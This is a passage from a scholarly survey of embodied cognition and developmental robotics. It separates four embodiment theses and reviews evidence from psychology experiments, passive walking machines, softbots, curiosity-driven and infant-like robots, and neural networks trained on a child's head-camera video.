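Brooks also cites the philosopher Mark Johnson for the idea that much of human language is metaphorically related to physical experience. That is a claim about people, and one could accept it without thinking that robots need bodies. *Embodied cognition* covers a whole family of such claims, and much of the argument about it comes from mixing them up. Four are worth separating, in rough order of strength:

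1. **The learning thesis.** An agent's body affects what it experiences and therefore what it learns.
2. **The reuse thesis.** People think and understand language partly with the same brain systems that they use to perceive and move.
3. **The shared-work thesis.** The body's physical form does some of the work that a controller or brain would otherwise have to do.
4. **The constitution thesis.** Bodily activity is part of what a mind is, so a mind without a body is impossible.

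Accepting one of these theses doesn't commit anyone to the ones above it. An engineer may accept the shared-work thesis and have no opinion about how people understand verbs.

### What a body lets an animal learn

Hardly anyone disputes the learning thesis. Richard Held and Alan Hein demonstrated it in 1963 with pairs of kittens that they kept in the dark except for three hours a day. During those hours, one kitten walked around inside a striped cylinder, and its movements pulled the other around in a small basket. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only one controlled what it saw. Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and avoided an apparent drop. The kittens that had ridden did neither, though they recovered within about two days of moving around freely in the light.

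Smaller differences between bodies also seem to matter. Körner, Castillo and colleagues (2023) report in *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* that right-handed people associate good things with the right side of space, and left-handed people associate them with the left. Right-handers could have learned this from expressions such as "right-hand man", but left-handers hear the same expressions, so their association more likely comes from their own experience.

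*Embodied language and early motor restriction* tested children who had grown up with limited movement because of a nerve injury at birth or a condition that stiffens the joints. In verbal fluency tests, they produced fewer words than other children their age, especially words for actions and occupations. They also did worse at matching actions to objects, but their general vocabulary and grammar did not differ significantly from those of the other children.

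This is decent evidence that moving helps children learn words for movements. It also suggests that the effect is limited, since the children had learned most of their language anyway. Some roboticists took the learning thesis as a reason to build robots that learn as infants do.

### Do people understand verbs with their muscles?

The reuse thesis is more controversial. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou set out its best-known version in 1999. In his account, when someone looks at a car, brain areas that handle vision, sound and movement become active, and the brain stores parts of this activity. Thinking about a car later partly re-creates that activity. Barsalou calls this *simulation*. The rival view is that the brain translates what it perceives into *amodal* symbols, which keep no trace of the sense they came from.

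Barsalou accepted representation. He argued that people can combine simulations, for example by imagining stripes on a horse. His theory is therefore an attempt to explain how remembered perceptions can form the recombinable concepts that Kirsh thought Brooks's robots lacked.

Abstract words are the obvious difficulty. George Lakoff, a linguist, and Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people understand many abstract things through physical ones. For instance, people say that prices rise and fall because they think of more as up. Körner and colleagues trace this to the way a pile gets taller as one adds to it, since objects can't pass through each other. They also describe a study of 97 signs for time in Uruguayan Sign Language. The signs that place events relative to the present, such as "future", used the front-to-back direction more than the other two, which fits the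 idea that the future lies ahead.

Such patterns are good evidence of how languages acquired their words and signs, but weaker evidence of what happens in a speaker's head today. A person who reads that share prices fell may well understand this without imagining anything falling.

Psychologists looked for signs that understanding a sentence involves preparing to move. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense. Some described movement towards the reader ("Art handed you the pen") and some described movement away ("You handed the pen to Art"). To answer yes, people moved a hand from a middle button to one either nearer to the body or further from it. They started sooner when their own movement matched the one in the sentence. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the difference was 155 milliseconds, nearly 9 per cent of the average response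 time of about 1,766 milliseconds. This *action-sentence compatibility effect* became one of the most cited findings in the field.

Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated a later version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part. The team preregistered the study, which means that it published its methods and analysis before collecting the data, so it could not choose whichever analysis gave the nicest result. People listened to 80 sentences, half of them nonsense, while holding down the middle button. A coloured square showed which button to press if the sentence made sense. The main measure was the time from the start of the sentence until the finger left the middle button. After exclusions, the analysis covered 1,278 people. In the 12 laboratories that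 tested native English speakers, the averages were:

| Movement in the sentence | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the listener | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Away from the listener | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

The matching response started 1 millisecond sooner for sentences about movement towards the listener and 1 millisecond later for sentences about movement away, so the two differences cancel out. The margin of error was about half a per cent either way, or roughly 10 milliseconds, and the team had decided in advance to treat any difference under 50 milliseconds as negligible. None of the 18 laboratories found a significant effect.

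Morey and colleagues warn against treating this as decisive evidence against the embodied approach, since they tested only one version of one task. Their warning is fair, but the effect had been important evidence for the reuse thesis. Even a reliable effect would be hard to interpret. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that people might be reacting to phrases such as "to you" at the end of a sentence, without simulating the whole event.

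### The by-product argument

Brain imaging also supports the reuse thesis. Körner and colleagues report that reading words like *pick*, *lick* and *kick* increases activity in the areas that control the hand, mouth and foot. In 2008 Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued that this doesn't show that the motor system helps people understand the words, because activity could spread to it from wherever the understanding happens. They compared the motor activity to the response of Pavlov's dog, which salivates when it hears a bell but doesn't recognise the bell by salivating.

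Mahon and Caramazza proposed that a concept has an abstract core, which sensory and motor information fills out on particular occasions. On this view, someone who could no longer move might lose some of the detail in their idea of a hammer but still know what a hammer is.

Both sides can therefore explain the same brain scans. A better test is to interfere with the motor system and see whether understanding changes. Vukovic, Feurra and colleagues (2017), in *Primary motor cortex functionally contributes to language comprehension*, applied magnetic pulses to the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand, and people became slower to judge the meaning of hand-related verbs than of other verbs. A preregistered 2024 study, *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of primary motor cortex does not change meaning construction*, found strong evidence that such stimulation does not change how people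 interpret sentences about actions. Further checks suggested that the stimulation had worked and that the study could have detected a small effect. The two results are compatible, because stimulation could slow a judgement without changing it, but the second should matter more to supporters of the reuse thesis.

The most ambitious recent study on the embodied side is *Action and abstraction* (Solana, Escámez and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers. Across eight experiments, a total of 880 people tapped a complicated rhythm with either their hands or their feet. They also read or heard descriptions of actions and chose between a concrete interpretation and a more abstract one. "Scoring a goal in soccer", for example, could mean kicking a ball into a net or getting ahead on the scoreboard. If people use the motor system to work out the physical details, tapping with the feet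 should affect how they interpret foot actions in particular.

The first four experiments all found an effect of this kind. When 15 seconds passed between the description and the choice, tapping pushed people towards abstract interpretations of actions with the same body part. When the delay was only a fifth of a second, it pushed them towards concrete ones. The team then preregistered four more experiments, and none of them found a significant effect. The last one repeated the third with more people, and the share of abstract choices shows how different the results were:

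| Experiment | People | Hand tappers, hand actions | Hand tappers, foot actions | Foot tappers, hand actions | Foot tappers, foot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 90 | 22% | 48% | 43% | 29% |
| Eighth | 140 | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |

In the eighth experiment, people made about the same choices whichever part of the body they tapped with.

Solana and colleagues think the effect is real but small. If so, each experiment had only about a 42 per cent chance of detecting it, and four successes out of eight would be unsurprising. They calculate that this outcome is nearly 5,000 times more likely if there is a small effect than if there is none. When they pooled all the data, the effect was clear, though they call this analysis exploratory because they had not preregistered it.

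The calculation doesn't account for which experiments succeeded. There are 70 ways to choose four experiments out of eight, and only one puts all the successes before preregistration and all the failures after it. A small effect also doesn't explain the third experiment, which had an odds ratio of about 8 (1 means no effect). The small effect that the team assumes would give an odds ratio of about 1.4. The pooled analysis includes the surprisingly large early results, so it can't show that they were sound. The preregistered experiments deserve more weight, and they give little support to the reuse thesis.

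Supporters of the thesis are more confident. The review *Dynamics of language grounding* (2025) describes the thesis's general claim as amply supported. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* reports that how much one word speeds up recognition of another depends mainly on how similarly people experience the things they name, and less on whether the words occur in similar contexts. This suggests that concepts contain a lot of information about experience. Mahon and Caramazza could accept that, because information about kicking might be stored outside the system that moves the foot.

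*Brain Signatures of Embodied Semantics and Language* describes the evidence from people with disabilities as mixed, so it doesn't settle the matter either. Action verbs activate the same region of the temporal lobe in sighted people and people blind from birth, so the activity there is probably not a replay of things they have seen. Overall, the evidence that people need simulation to understand language is weak. Simulation may still help a little, or people may use it when they want to imagine a scene in detail.

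### Walking without a controller

The shared-work thesis has much clearer evidence, and it comes from engineering. Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built two-legged machines that could walk down a gentle slope with no motors, sensors or computer. A step works like this:

1. The machine's weight rests on one leg, and the body tips forward over that foot like an upside-down pendulum.
2. The other leg swings forward from the hip like an ordinary pendulum. In the versions with knees, the knee bends by itself and then straightens against a stop.
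3. The swinging foot hits the ground, which costs some energy.
4. The machine is now slightly further down the slope, and gravity has replaced the lost energy. The legs exchange roles.

With the right leg lengths, weights and foot shapes, the walk also corrects itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each step leaves 60 per cent of a small wobble. After ten steps, 0.6¹⁰ or about 0.6 per cent of the wobble remains, although nothing has measured it. A large enough push still knocks the machine over.

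Engineers compare the efficiency of walkers by their *cost of transport*, which is the energy used divided by weight times distance. For a machine walking down a slope, the energy is its weight times the height it descends, so the cost of transport is the height divided by the distance. On a slope that drops 1 metre in 40, it is 0.025.

A passive walker needs another source of energy to walk on level ground. In 2005 Steve Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues described a Cornell University robot that added small motors to the passive design to push off with the ankles. Its total cost of transport was about 0.2, roughly the same as a person's. They estimated the figure at about 3.2 for Honda's humanoid Asimo, which used motors to control its joint angles throughout each step. At those rates, a 50-kilogram body would use about 98 and 1,570 kilojoules respectively to walk 1 kilometre.

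The comparison is unfair to Asimo, which could also turn, stop and climb stairs, and used some of its energy on things other than walking. But the gap is even wider when only the mechanical work of the motors is counted, at about 0.055 for the Cornell robot and 1.6 for Asimo. So Asimo's motors did much of their work forcing its legs through movements that better-designed legs would have made by themselves.

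A suitable body leaves the controller with an easier problem. Brooks made a similar point when he wrote that a robot's intelligence comes from its sensors and its physical coupling to the world as well as from its computer. People sometimes go further and say that the body computes, which is a bit misleading, since a stone that rolls downhill doesn't compute its path.

The argument is harder to extend from walking to thinking. Children who count on their fingers use the body to keep track of a number, much as Herbert used its closed hand to keep track of a can. But they could also use pebbles or a sheet of paper, and most eventually count in their heads. So the body can help with thinking, but for counting at least, something else can usually do the same job.

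### The mind as bodily activity

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the biologist Varela, the philosopher Thompson and the psychologist Rosch went further, drawing on Merleau-Ponty and on Buddhist accounts of experience. They rejected the assumption, common to classical AI and much of psychology, that a mind's job is to form an internal picture of a world that is already there. They held that cognition is *enaction*, in which an organism brings about a meaningful world through the way it acts, and that the mind consists in this activity.

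Colour was Varela, Thompson and Rosch's main example. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor in the eye, while pigeons have at least four, so two surfaces that look identical to a person may look different to a pigeon, and neither animal is wrong. They concluded that colours depend on a shared history of bodies and environments, and are neither independent of perceivers nor simply made up by them. They also used Held and Hein's kittens to argue that seeing is more about guiding action than extracting features from an image.

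These examples strongly support the learning thesis. The constitution thesis requires a further inference, from the fact that the body affects the mind to the conclusion that bodily activity is part of the mind. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to this kind of inference. A person can't think without a heartbeat, for example, but that doesn't make the heartbeat part of thinking. The kittens' quick recovery also suggests that most of their visual system was already in place and that they had lacked practice using it.

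People with almost total paralysis are a harder case. After a stroke, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little more than one eyelid, yet he composed a book and dictated it letter by letter by blinking. If thinking consisted in moving around and perceiving the results, he should have lost most of his ability to think. An enactivist can answer that Bauby had a lifetime of movement behind him and that his living body was still regulating itself. That may be right, but the first point supports only the learning thesis. The second changes the thesis from one about movement to one about being alive, which is close to what Varela had argued earlier with the biologist Humberto Maturana. Dreyfus's view that skill depends on needs and a shared way of life has a similar difficulty, because he also has to say which features of human life are essential.

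### Software in place of robots

Etzioni's 1993 reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, concerned research strategy. He agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robots were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for this. He proposed using software test beds, which are also real environments, are cheaper to experiment with, and avoid problems of perception and movement that he considered difficult but peripheral.

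Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994), in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, describe a program of this kind, a *softbot* named Rodney. Its effectors were commands that change things in the Unix operating system, for example by renaming or compressing a file. Its sensors were commands that return information, such as a list of the files in a directory. A user could ask it to compress, at midnight, every file over 10 megabytes that nobody had changed for more than a week. Rodney had explicit goals and a planner descended from STRIPS, and Etzioni and colleagues contrast it with a "Brooksian Creature" that merely follows built-in instincts.

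But Rodney couldn't plan everything in advance, because nobody knows the name of every file on a large network, and other users keep changing things. So it marked some facts as unknown and ran commands to find them out while still planning. This raised a problem that Shakey's programmers would have recognised. Suppose the goal is to find a file called "core-dump" and delete it. A simple planner might achieve the first part by renaming somebody's paper "core-dump", and then delete the paper. To prevent this, Rodney's programmers distinguished goals it could reach by changing the world from those it could reach only by looking.

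In Brooks's terms, Rodney was situated but not embodied. It at least partly satisfied his practical reason for using robots, because its environment was not a simulation that the researchers had designed to suit their theory. It also addressed some of his concern about meaning, because its name for a file referred to an actual file, which it could inspect, move or delete.

The dispute between Etzioni and Brooks was about which problems are peripheral. Etzioni and colleagues list sensor noise and the representation of shapes and liquids among the problems researchers can avoid by working in software, while Brooks thought that perception and movement were most of what intelligence had to deal with. Etzioni's program Rodney doesn't settle the dispute, since it did only what its planner and some forty hand-coded commands allowed. Nor is it evidence about how people understand verbs or whether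 legs can simplify walking. It does show that a system can have a real environment, and act on the things it represents, without a body.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, turn this into a claim about intelligence itself. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Grounding, for them, is the mechanism that gives symbols consistent meanings by tying them to things outside the symbols. They then define intelligence as having four characteristics and argue that an agent could have each of them without a body:

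- **Motivation.** The agent must rank some states as better than others. The ranking has to come from outside the symbols, so this requires grounding.
- **Prediction.** Language models predict text extremely well from statistical patterns, so this requires neither grounding nor a body.
- **Understanding of causes.** The agent must act and see what changes. The environment needs consistent rules but can be digital.
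- **Learning from experience.** The agent needs a grounded way to tell good outcomes from bad ones and a method of improving. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human in this way.

To show that one agent could have all four, they imagine a language model that has to earn money online. It writes and sells small programs, keeps notes in files, compares what each activity earns and expands the profitable ones. A cooperative person sets the goal, transfers money and gets the model past checks that keep bots out, but contributes no ideas.

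The argument about bodies is fairly convincing if one accepts Ma and Narayanan's definition, though they acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. The argument that intelligence requires grounding is weaker, because they use "grounding" very loosely. They count human ratings of a model's answers as grounding, although a rating doesn't connect the word "pear" to pears. In chess, the learner needs only a rule that determines who has won, and that rule is part of the game. If this is enough, almost any program with a score is grounded, and Harnad's question about what its words refer to is still unanswered.

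Ma and Narayanan don't dispute the learning thesis. They allow that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. The reuse thesis is about human brains, so an intelligent program without a body wouldn't refute it. Their argument doesn't refute the shared-work thesis either. They say that a computer's physical form doesn't influence its computations. That is true of an agent that sells software, but an agent that has to walk will still need less control if it has good legs.

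They do contradict the constitution thesis. They disagree with Maturana and Varela, who treated living itself as a process of cognition, and argue that survival is only a very difficult goal in a complicated environment and that a digital agent could have an equally demanding one. An enactivist would answer that survival isn't a goal somebody assigned to the organism. An organism that fails at it no longer exists, whereas the software seller can fail and carry on with a new task.

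Organisms have something at stake and present programs don't, but it's unclear why this should matter to intelligence. Ma and Narayanan say that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. Someone who thinks a mind must have something at stake can accept this and still deny that the algorithm has a mind. But on that view, the constitution thesis doesn't predict that programs without bodies will fail at any particular task, and Brooks's claim about how to build intelligent machines needs separate evidence.

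## Robots that develop like infants

Brooks began looking for such evidence in 1993, when he turned from robots modelled on insects to one modelled on a person. By then most roboticists accepted that a robot needs fast reactive layers. But Brooks (1993) complained in *The Engineering of Physical Grounding* that classical cognitive scientists still felt secure because the changes were only peripheral. They could concede that walking is reactive and still treat thought as the manipulation of symbols. They would find it harder to dismiss a robot with eyes, ears and hands that interacted with people.

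Roboticists also had a practical reason to be interested in infants. Connell had arranged Herbert's forty behaviours by hand, and nobody could do that for everything a person can do. Turing had suggested in 1950 that building a machine like a child and educating it might be easier than building one like an adult.

### Cog

*Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) set out a five-year plan to build a series of humanoid robots. Brooks and Stein wanted to make a dexterous general-purpose robot and to study human cognition by building rival theories into the robots and comparing the results. For example, they hoped to show that a humanoid that acts continuously on what it senses behaves more like a person than one that builds an elaborate model of the world.

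Their view of symbols was milder than the one Brooks had held in 1990. They expected symbols to be useful for describing what the robot did, as in "It put the red blocks together", even if nothing inside the robot corresponded to them. They also expected that the processes that normally respond to an object would later run without it, and that the robot's behaviour would then start to look symbolic. This idea was more a hope than a design, and it is close to what Barsalou later called simulation.

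The robot, Cog, had a human shape from the waist up, with 21 independent movements, cameras, microphones, a sense of balance and sensors for the position of its own body. As an example of development, Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1998), in *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*, describe how it reused one skill to learn another. Cog learned to point at things like this:

1. It practised moving its eyes to bring an object to the centre of its view. This gave it a map from positions in the image to eye movements.
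2. It reached towards a target and found its own hand in the image.
3. The eye-movement map turned the gap between hand and target into an error that the arm could learn from.
4. The program used this error to adjust a second map, from where the eyes were pointing to how the arm should move.

Without the first map, a person would have had to supply the error. Learning also made the robot easier to rebuild. MIT News reports that Cog relearned its eye movements after the group gave it a new head with completely different mechanics and reran the same software.

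The Cog group also programmed the robot to find faces, locate the eyes in them and copy a nod or a shake of the head. These skills fell far short of the thinking the project had set out to explain. Cog never learned to talk, and work on it stopped around 2003.

### What developmental roboticists claimed

In 2001 Minoru Asada of Osaka University and three colleagues named a broader programme in *Cognitive Developmental Robotics as a New Paradigm for the Design of Humanoid Robots*. They proposed that engineers should give a robot the means to develop, and surroundings that help it do so, instead of programming it with their own understanding of a task. *Developmental robotics*, a 2003 survey of the new field by Lungarella, Metta and colleagues, reports that engineers wanted better robots and scientists wanted to test theories of development by implementing them in robots.

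The central claim was that abilities develop in stages, with later ones building on earlier ones. A baby can't reach well, for instance, until it can hold its head and trunk steady. Lungarella and colleagues add that a baby's limitations may help it, since blurred vision reduces how much information it has to deal with. They also warn that the stages are only a rough description, because real development has sudden spurts and occasional steps backwards.

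Developmental roboticists also claimed that a body structures the information it receives. It is hard for a program to find the boundaries between objects in a picture of a cluttered table. In 2003 Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had Cog sweep its arm across a table. Whatever moved together when the arm hit it was probably a single object, so even a clumsy poke revealed much of what would otherwise take a complicated vision program to find.

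Lungarella and Gómez (2009), in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, made a very strong version of this claim. They wrote that without interaction a learner would face a mass of unstructured data and might, in the worst case, be unable to learn, and that an organism that used its full complexity from the start would never learn anything.

Caregivers make learning easier by removing distractions, pointing out what matters and helping a child through the difficult part of a task. Psychologists call this help *scaffolding*. Asada and seven colleagues gave social learning a large place in a 2009 survey of the field, though they began with development before birth and a simulated foetus whose muscles and nervous system produced movements that nobody had programmed.

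Robots can test theories of animal behavior, and bees are a simpler case than infants. *On the Impact of Robotics in Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences* (Oudeyer, 2010) describes robots that tested how bees fly down the middle of a corridor. Biologists thought a bee might compare how fast the scene moves past each eye. Robots that did this by reflex kept to the middle much as bees do, but they sometimes went wrong near surfaces without texture and needed some short-term memory to match the bees. The experiments showed that the movement of the scene carries enough information, but that simple reflexes don't make full use of it.

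A robot that develops like an infant can show that a theory of infant development would work, but not that infants develop the same way, because a different mechanism might produce the same behaviour.

### Curiosity as learning progress

A robot without a set task needs a way to choose what to do. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) points out that babies often ignore the toy an adult offers and play with keys or a magazine. Roboticists, by contrast, usually hand-designed a series of easier versions of each task, which is impractical for a robot that should learn thousands of tasks. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Verena Hafner, who worked at a Sony laboratory in Paris, wanted the robot to find such a series itself.

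Their robot tries to predict what its sensors will register after each action. One way to make it curious is to reward it for large prediction errors, but then it will stare for hours at a television showing static, because static is so hard to predict. Another way is to reward it when its error falls from one moment to the next. But then it can earn rewards by opening and closing its eyes in front of the static, because its error drops sharply each time it closes them, although it has learned nothing.

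Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's answer was to compare errors only between similar situations:

1. The robot stores what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. To predict the result of an action, it finds the most similar stored case and assumes the same thing will happen.
2. When a group of stored cases gets too large (more than 50, in the 2004 version), the program splits it in two so that the outcomes within each half are as alike as possible. The groups gradually come to correspond to different activities.
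3. Each group keeps a record of its own prediction errors.
4. The robot considers a sample of possible actions and chooses one from the group that has recently improved most. Some of the time, it acts at random instead.

The error E is the squared difference between the predicted and actual sensor values. If Ē(t) is the average of a group's latest errors, and Ē(t − τ) is the same average a little earlier, the reward is the *learning progress*:

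LP(t) = Ē(t − τ) − Ē(t)

*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes the reward as proportional to the decrease in prediction errors. Here is a made-up case with three activities, where each arrow runs from the earlier average error to the latest one:

| Activity | Error at first | Progress | Error later on | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the head | 0.30 → 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0 |
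| Biting | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 → 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Watching people walk past | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 |

At first the robot mostly turns its head. Once it can predict the results, it gets no more reward for head-turning and moves on to biting. It never spends long watching people, whose movements it can't learn to predict. The random actions matter because they give the robot enough experience of biting to detect that it is improving.

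The researchers first tried the method on a simulated wheeled robot that could make sounds. High sounds made a toy jump to the robot, medium sounds made the toy stop, and low sounds made it move at random. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. This was easy after a high sound and impossible after a low one. It was harder after a medium sound than after a high one because the distance depended on how the robot's wheels turned. The robot spent about 250 actions trying every kind of action, then concentrated on high sounds and later on medium ones. Over 100 runs, it mastered prediction after medium sounds about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

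They then put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot could turn its head, bite and strike with a leg, and it had three yes-or-no sensors. These registered whether a toy was in view, whether there was something in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. One run went like this:

1. The robot acted at random and hardly ever bit or hit a toy.
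2. It stopped biting and hitting, and just looked around.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It struck out in all directions.
5. It moved its gaze around one of the toys, so that the toy kept going in and out of view.
6. It turned to the toy it could bite, and often succeeded in biting it.
7. It turned to the other toy and often hit it.

*What do we learn about development from baby robots?* (2015) reports that the same broad stages often appear when researchers repeat the experiment. To find out how often, the team recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a program to predict their results and used it to simulate 200 runs. The robot went through a period of regularly biting the right toy in every run, and a period of regularly hitting the other toy in 78 per cent of them. But only 34 per cent showed the whole pattern, in which the robot looked around first and made aimless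 bites and blows before well-aimed ones. Infants also vary, and some crawl before they can sit.

The experiment is good evidence that a sequence of stages can appear without anyone programming it. Still, the designers influenced the sequence. Looking around had two adjustable settings, biting had three and hitting had four, and the robot usually took up these activities in that order. The team also put patterned tags on the toys so that the camera could detect them. The robot waited for everything to stop moving before it acted again, and it never had to cope with the lasting effects of its actions.

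### Learning from a caregiver

Children learn what other people are talking about partly through *joint attention*, which means looking at the same thing as someone else, often by following their gaze. In *How does an infant acquire the ability of joint attention?* (2003), Nagai, Hosoda and Asada tested whether a robot could learn to do this without being told whether it had looked at the right thing.

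Their robot had a camera that could turn, and the robot faced a person who looked at one of several objects. The robot had a built-in tendency to turn the camera towards anything eye-catching. Whenever an object ended up in the middle of its view, a neural network learned to link the picture of the person's face with the movement the camera had just made, even if the person was looking at a different object. As training went on, the robot relied more on the network and less on its built-in tendency.

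This works even though much of the training data is wrong. Suppose there are four objects and the researchers keep moving them around. When the person looks to the far left, the robot turns to the correct object by chance about a quarter of the time, always by moving to the far left. The rest of the time it turns in all sorts of directions, so the network learns the one movement that regularly goes with that face.

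The robot's success rate rose from about chance to well above it. It also learned to follow a gaze to objects outside its initial field of view, which infants don't manage until their second year. Nagai and colleagues concluded that their model could explain how infants develop the ability. The model does show that gaze-following can develop without a teacher's corrections. But attending to something together also involves each person realising that the other is attending to it, and the robot had only learned to connect pictures with movements.

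Speech poses another problem, because a baby's mouth and throat are too small to produce the same sounds as an adult's. In *A Constructive Model of Mother-Infant Interaction towards Infant's Vowel Articulation*, Yoshikawa, Koga and colleagues propose that parents solve it by imitating the baby. Their robot made sounds by passing air through a soft tube that motors could squeeze into different shapes. It made these sounds at random, and when one resembled a Japanese vowel, a person repeated the vowel in a normal voice. The robot linked the sound it heard to the shape its tube had just been in. It eventually learned to answer the person's vowels with its own versions, although the two voices never sounded the same.

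The experiment makes it plausible that being imitated helps, but it doesn't show how much, since babies also hear a lot of speech that isn't a reply to them.

### Why the skills did not add up

Each of these robots learned one thing in a setting that researchers had designed for it. The robot that followed a gaze couldn't speak, for example, and the vowels that another robot learned to make didn't refer to anything. Developmental roboticists struggled to combine learned skills, much as Brooks had struggled to make many behaviours cooperate. Cog's pointing did show one skill helping with the next, but nobody extended the chain far enough to produce anything like a toddler's abilities. Lungarella and Gómez admitted in 2009 that no general theory of developing systems had emerged, and that the field's success would depend on finding one.

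More time on the play mat wouldn't have helped the robots much, though one reply is that they had very little. A run took less than a day, while a baby is awake for something like 4,000 hours in its first year. But once the robot could predict what happened when it bit or hit the toys, its reward would have fallen to nothing. To keep learning, it would have needed richer surroundings, more ways of moving and some way of combining what it had learned, and nobody knew how to provide the last of these.

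It was also hard to tell which methods were better. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan complain that roboticists had defined intrinsic motivation to suit each project. They suggest sorting the definitions by what the robot measures, such as its predictions, its success at reaching goals it has set itself, or patterns among its sensors. Oudeyer also wrote in 2010 that researchers often forgot earlier robot experiments and rediscovered the same things, which slowed the field.

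A European project provided part of the solution by designing iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a three-and-a-half-year-old child with 53 independent movements. The project published the designs so that other laboratories could build the same robot. Sharing a robot makes experiments easier to repeat, but they still aren't comparable if every laboratory gives it a different task.

iCub did contribute to what is perhaps the best case of a robot testing a theory of infancy. In *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects* (2015), Anthony Morse, Linda Smith and colleagues studied a known effect. If a child repeatedly sees one toy on the left and another on the right, then hears a new name while looking at the empty space on the left, the child connects the name with the toy that used to be there. The team programmed iCub on the theory that the child's posture links the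 toy to the name. The robot reproduced the effect and also predicted that a change of posture, such as from sitting to standing, would interfere with it. They then tested infants and found that it did.

Here the robot's behaviour gave the researchers a prediction they could test on children, which is much better than showing that its stages of development resemble a child's. The result is a success for the programme's scientific aim, but it does little for the hope of growing a generally intelligent machine.

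### Learning words from one child's head camera

In 2024, *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* provided a fairly direct test of Lungarella and Gómez's claim that a learner needs interaction. Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a neural network on video from a camera that one boy wore on his head, on and off, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period, which contained 600,000 still images and 37,500 utterances, mostly things adults said to him.

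One part of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same with an utterance. The network scores how well the two lists match. Training raises the scores of images and utterances that occurred together, relative to those that didn't. For example, if the right utterance for an image scores 2 and three wrong ones score 0, the network gives the right one a probability of e²/(e² + 3), or about 71 per cent, which further training pushes towards 100 per cent.

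To test the network, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four images from the boy's video, only one of which showed a ball. Across 22 words it picked the right image 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A network trained on the same material, but with the utterances shuffled so that they no longer matched the images, scored only 27 per cent. On uncluttered photographs of objects the boy had never seen, the original network was right about 35 per cent of the time, so what it had learned generalised only slightly.

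This network never moved, chose what to look at or got a response to anything it did. It also started with its full complexity. So neither of Lungarella and Gómez's strong claims is true of learning in general. In Harnad's terms, the network had learned to attach names to categories of things it could see, although 22 mostly concrete nouns are a small part of a language.

A defender of the developmental approach can point out that the boy was interacting with his surroundings even if the network wasn't. He turned his head towards things and picked them up, and his parents talked about what he was doing, so the video was already better organised than one from a camera on a shelf. Held and Hein's passive kittens were in a similar position to the network, but nobody tested whether they could tell a ball from a box.

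The boy's activity may well have made the words easier to learn, but it wasn't necessary either. Vong and colleagues gave the same test to CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, and it scored 67 per cent. CLIP had seen roughly 10,000 times as many captions as the boy's network had utterances. The comparison somewhat favours the boy's network, which was tested on scenes from his own home. Still, it suggests that interaction reduces the amount of data a learner needs, and that a very large amount of data can make up for a lack of interaction. Similarly, in the simulation with the noisy toy, the robot that acted at random did learn, but it took 2.6 times as long.

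Later studies have strengthened the 2024 result. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Vong and Lake (2025) used over 500 hours of video from three children, with automatically transcribed speech. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to connect words with objects, though what they learned varied from child to child. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Xueyi Ke and colleagues (2025) examined the original network and found units that responded to kinds of object whose names were not in its vocabulary. The network had apparently formed some visual categories before it had words for them, the order Harnad had proposed.

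Other researchers have tried adding a sort of caregiver. BabyLM is a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, which is closer to what a child hears than the trillions that large models get. In 2025 its organisers added a category in which a small model could learn from a larger one's feedback. They found that this could produce good models, but the best results in the competition tended to come from new training methods and network designs. Feedback from a teacher looks helpful here but, again, not essential.

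Roboticists have continued to work on play. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) cites Kaplan and Oudeyer's work on intrinsic motivation and newer work on robots that set their own goals or learn from watching people play. But a robot driven by a language model no longer has to learn, as the AIBO did, that it can bite a toy only when the toy is in front of it.

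## Can text-trained models refer to the world?

A language model can tell a robot to put a toy in a box because it has learned from text how people use words like "toy" and "box". This raises Harnad's question about symbols again. Do the model's words refer to toys and boxes, or do they do so only for the people who read the output?

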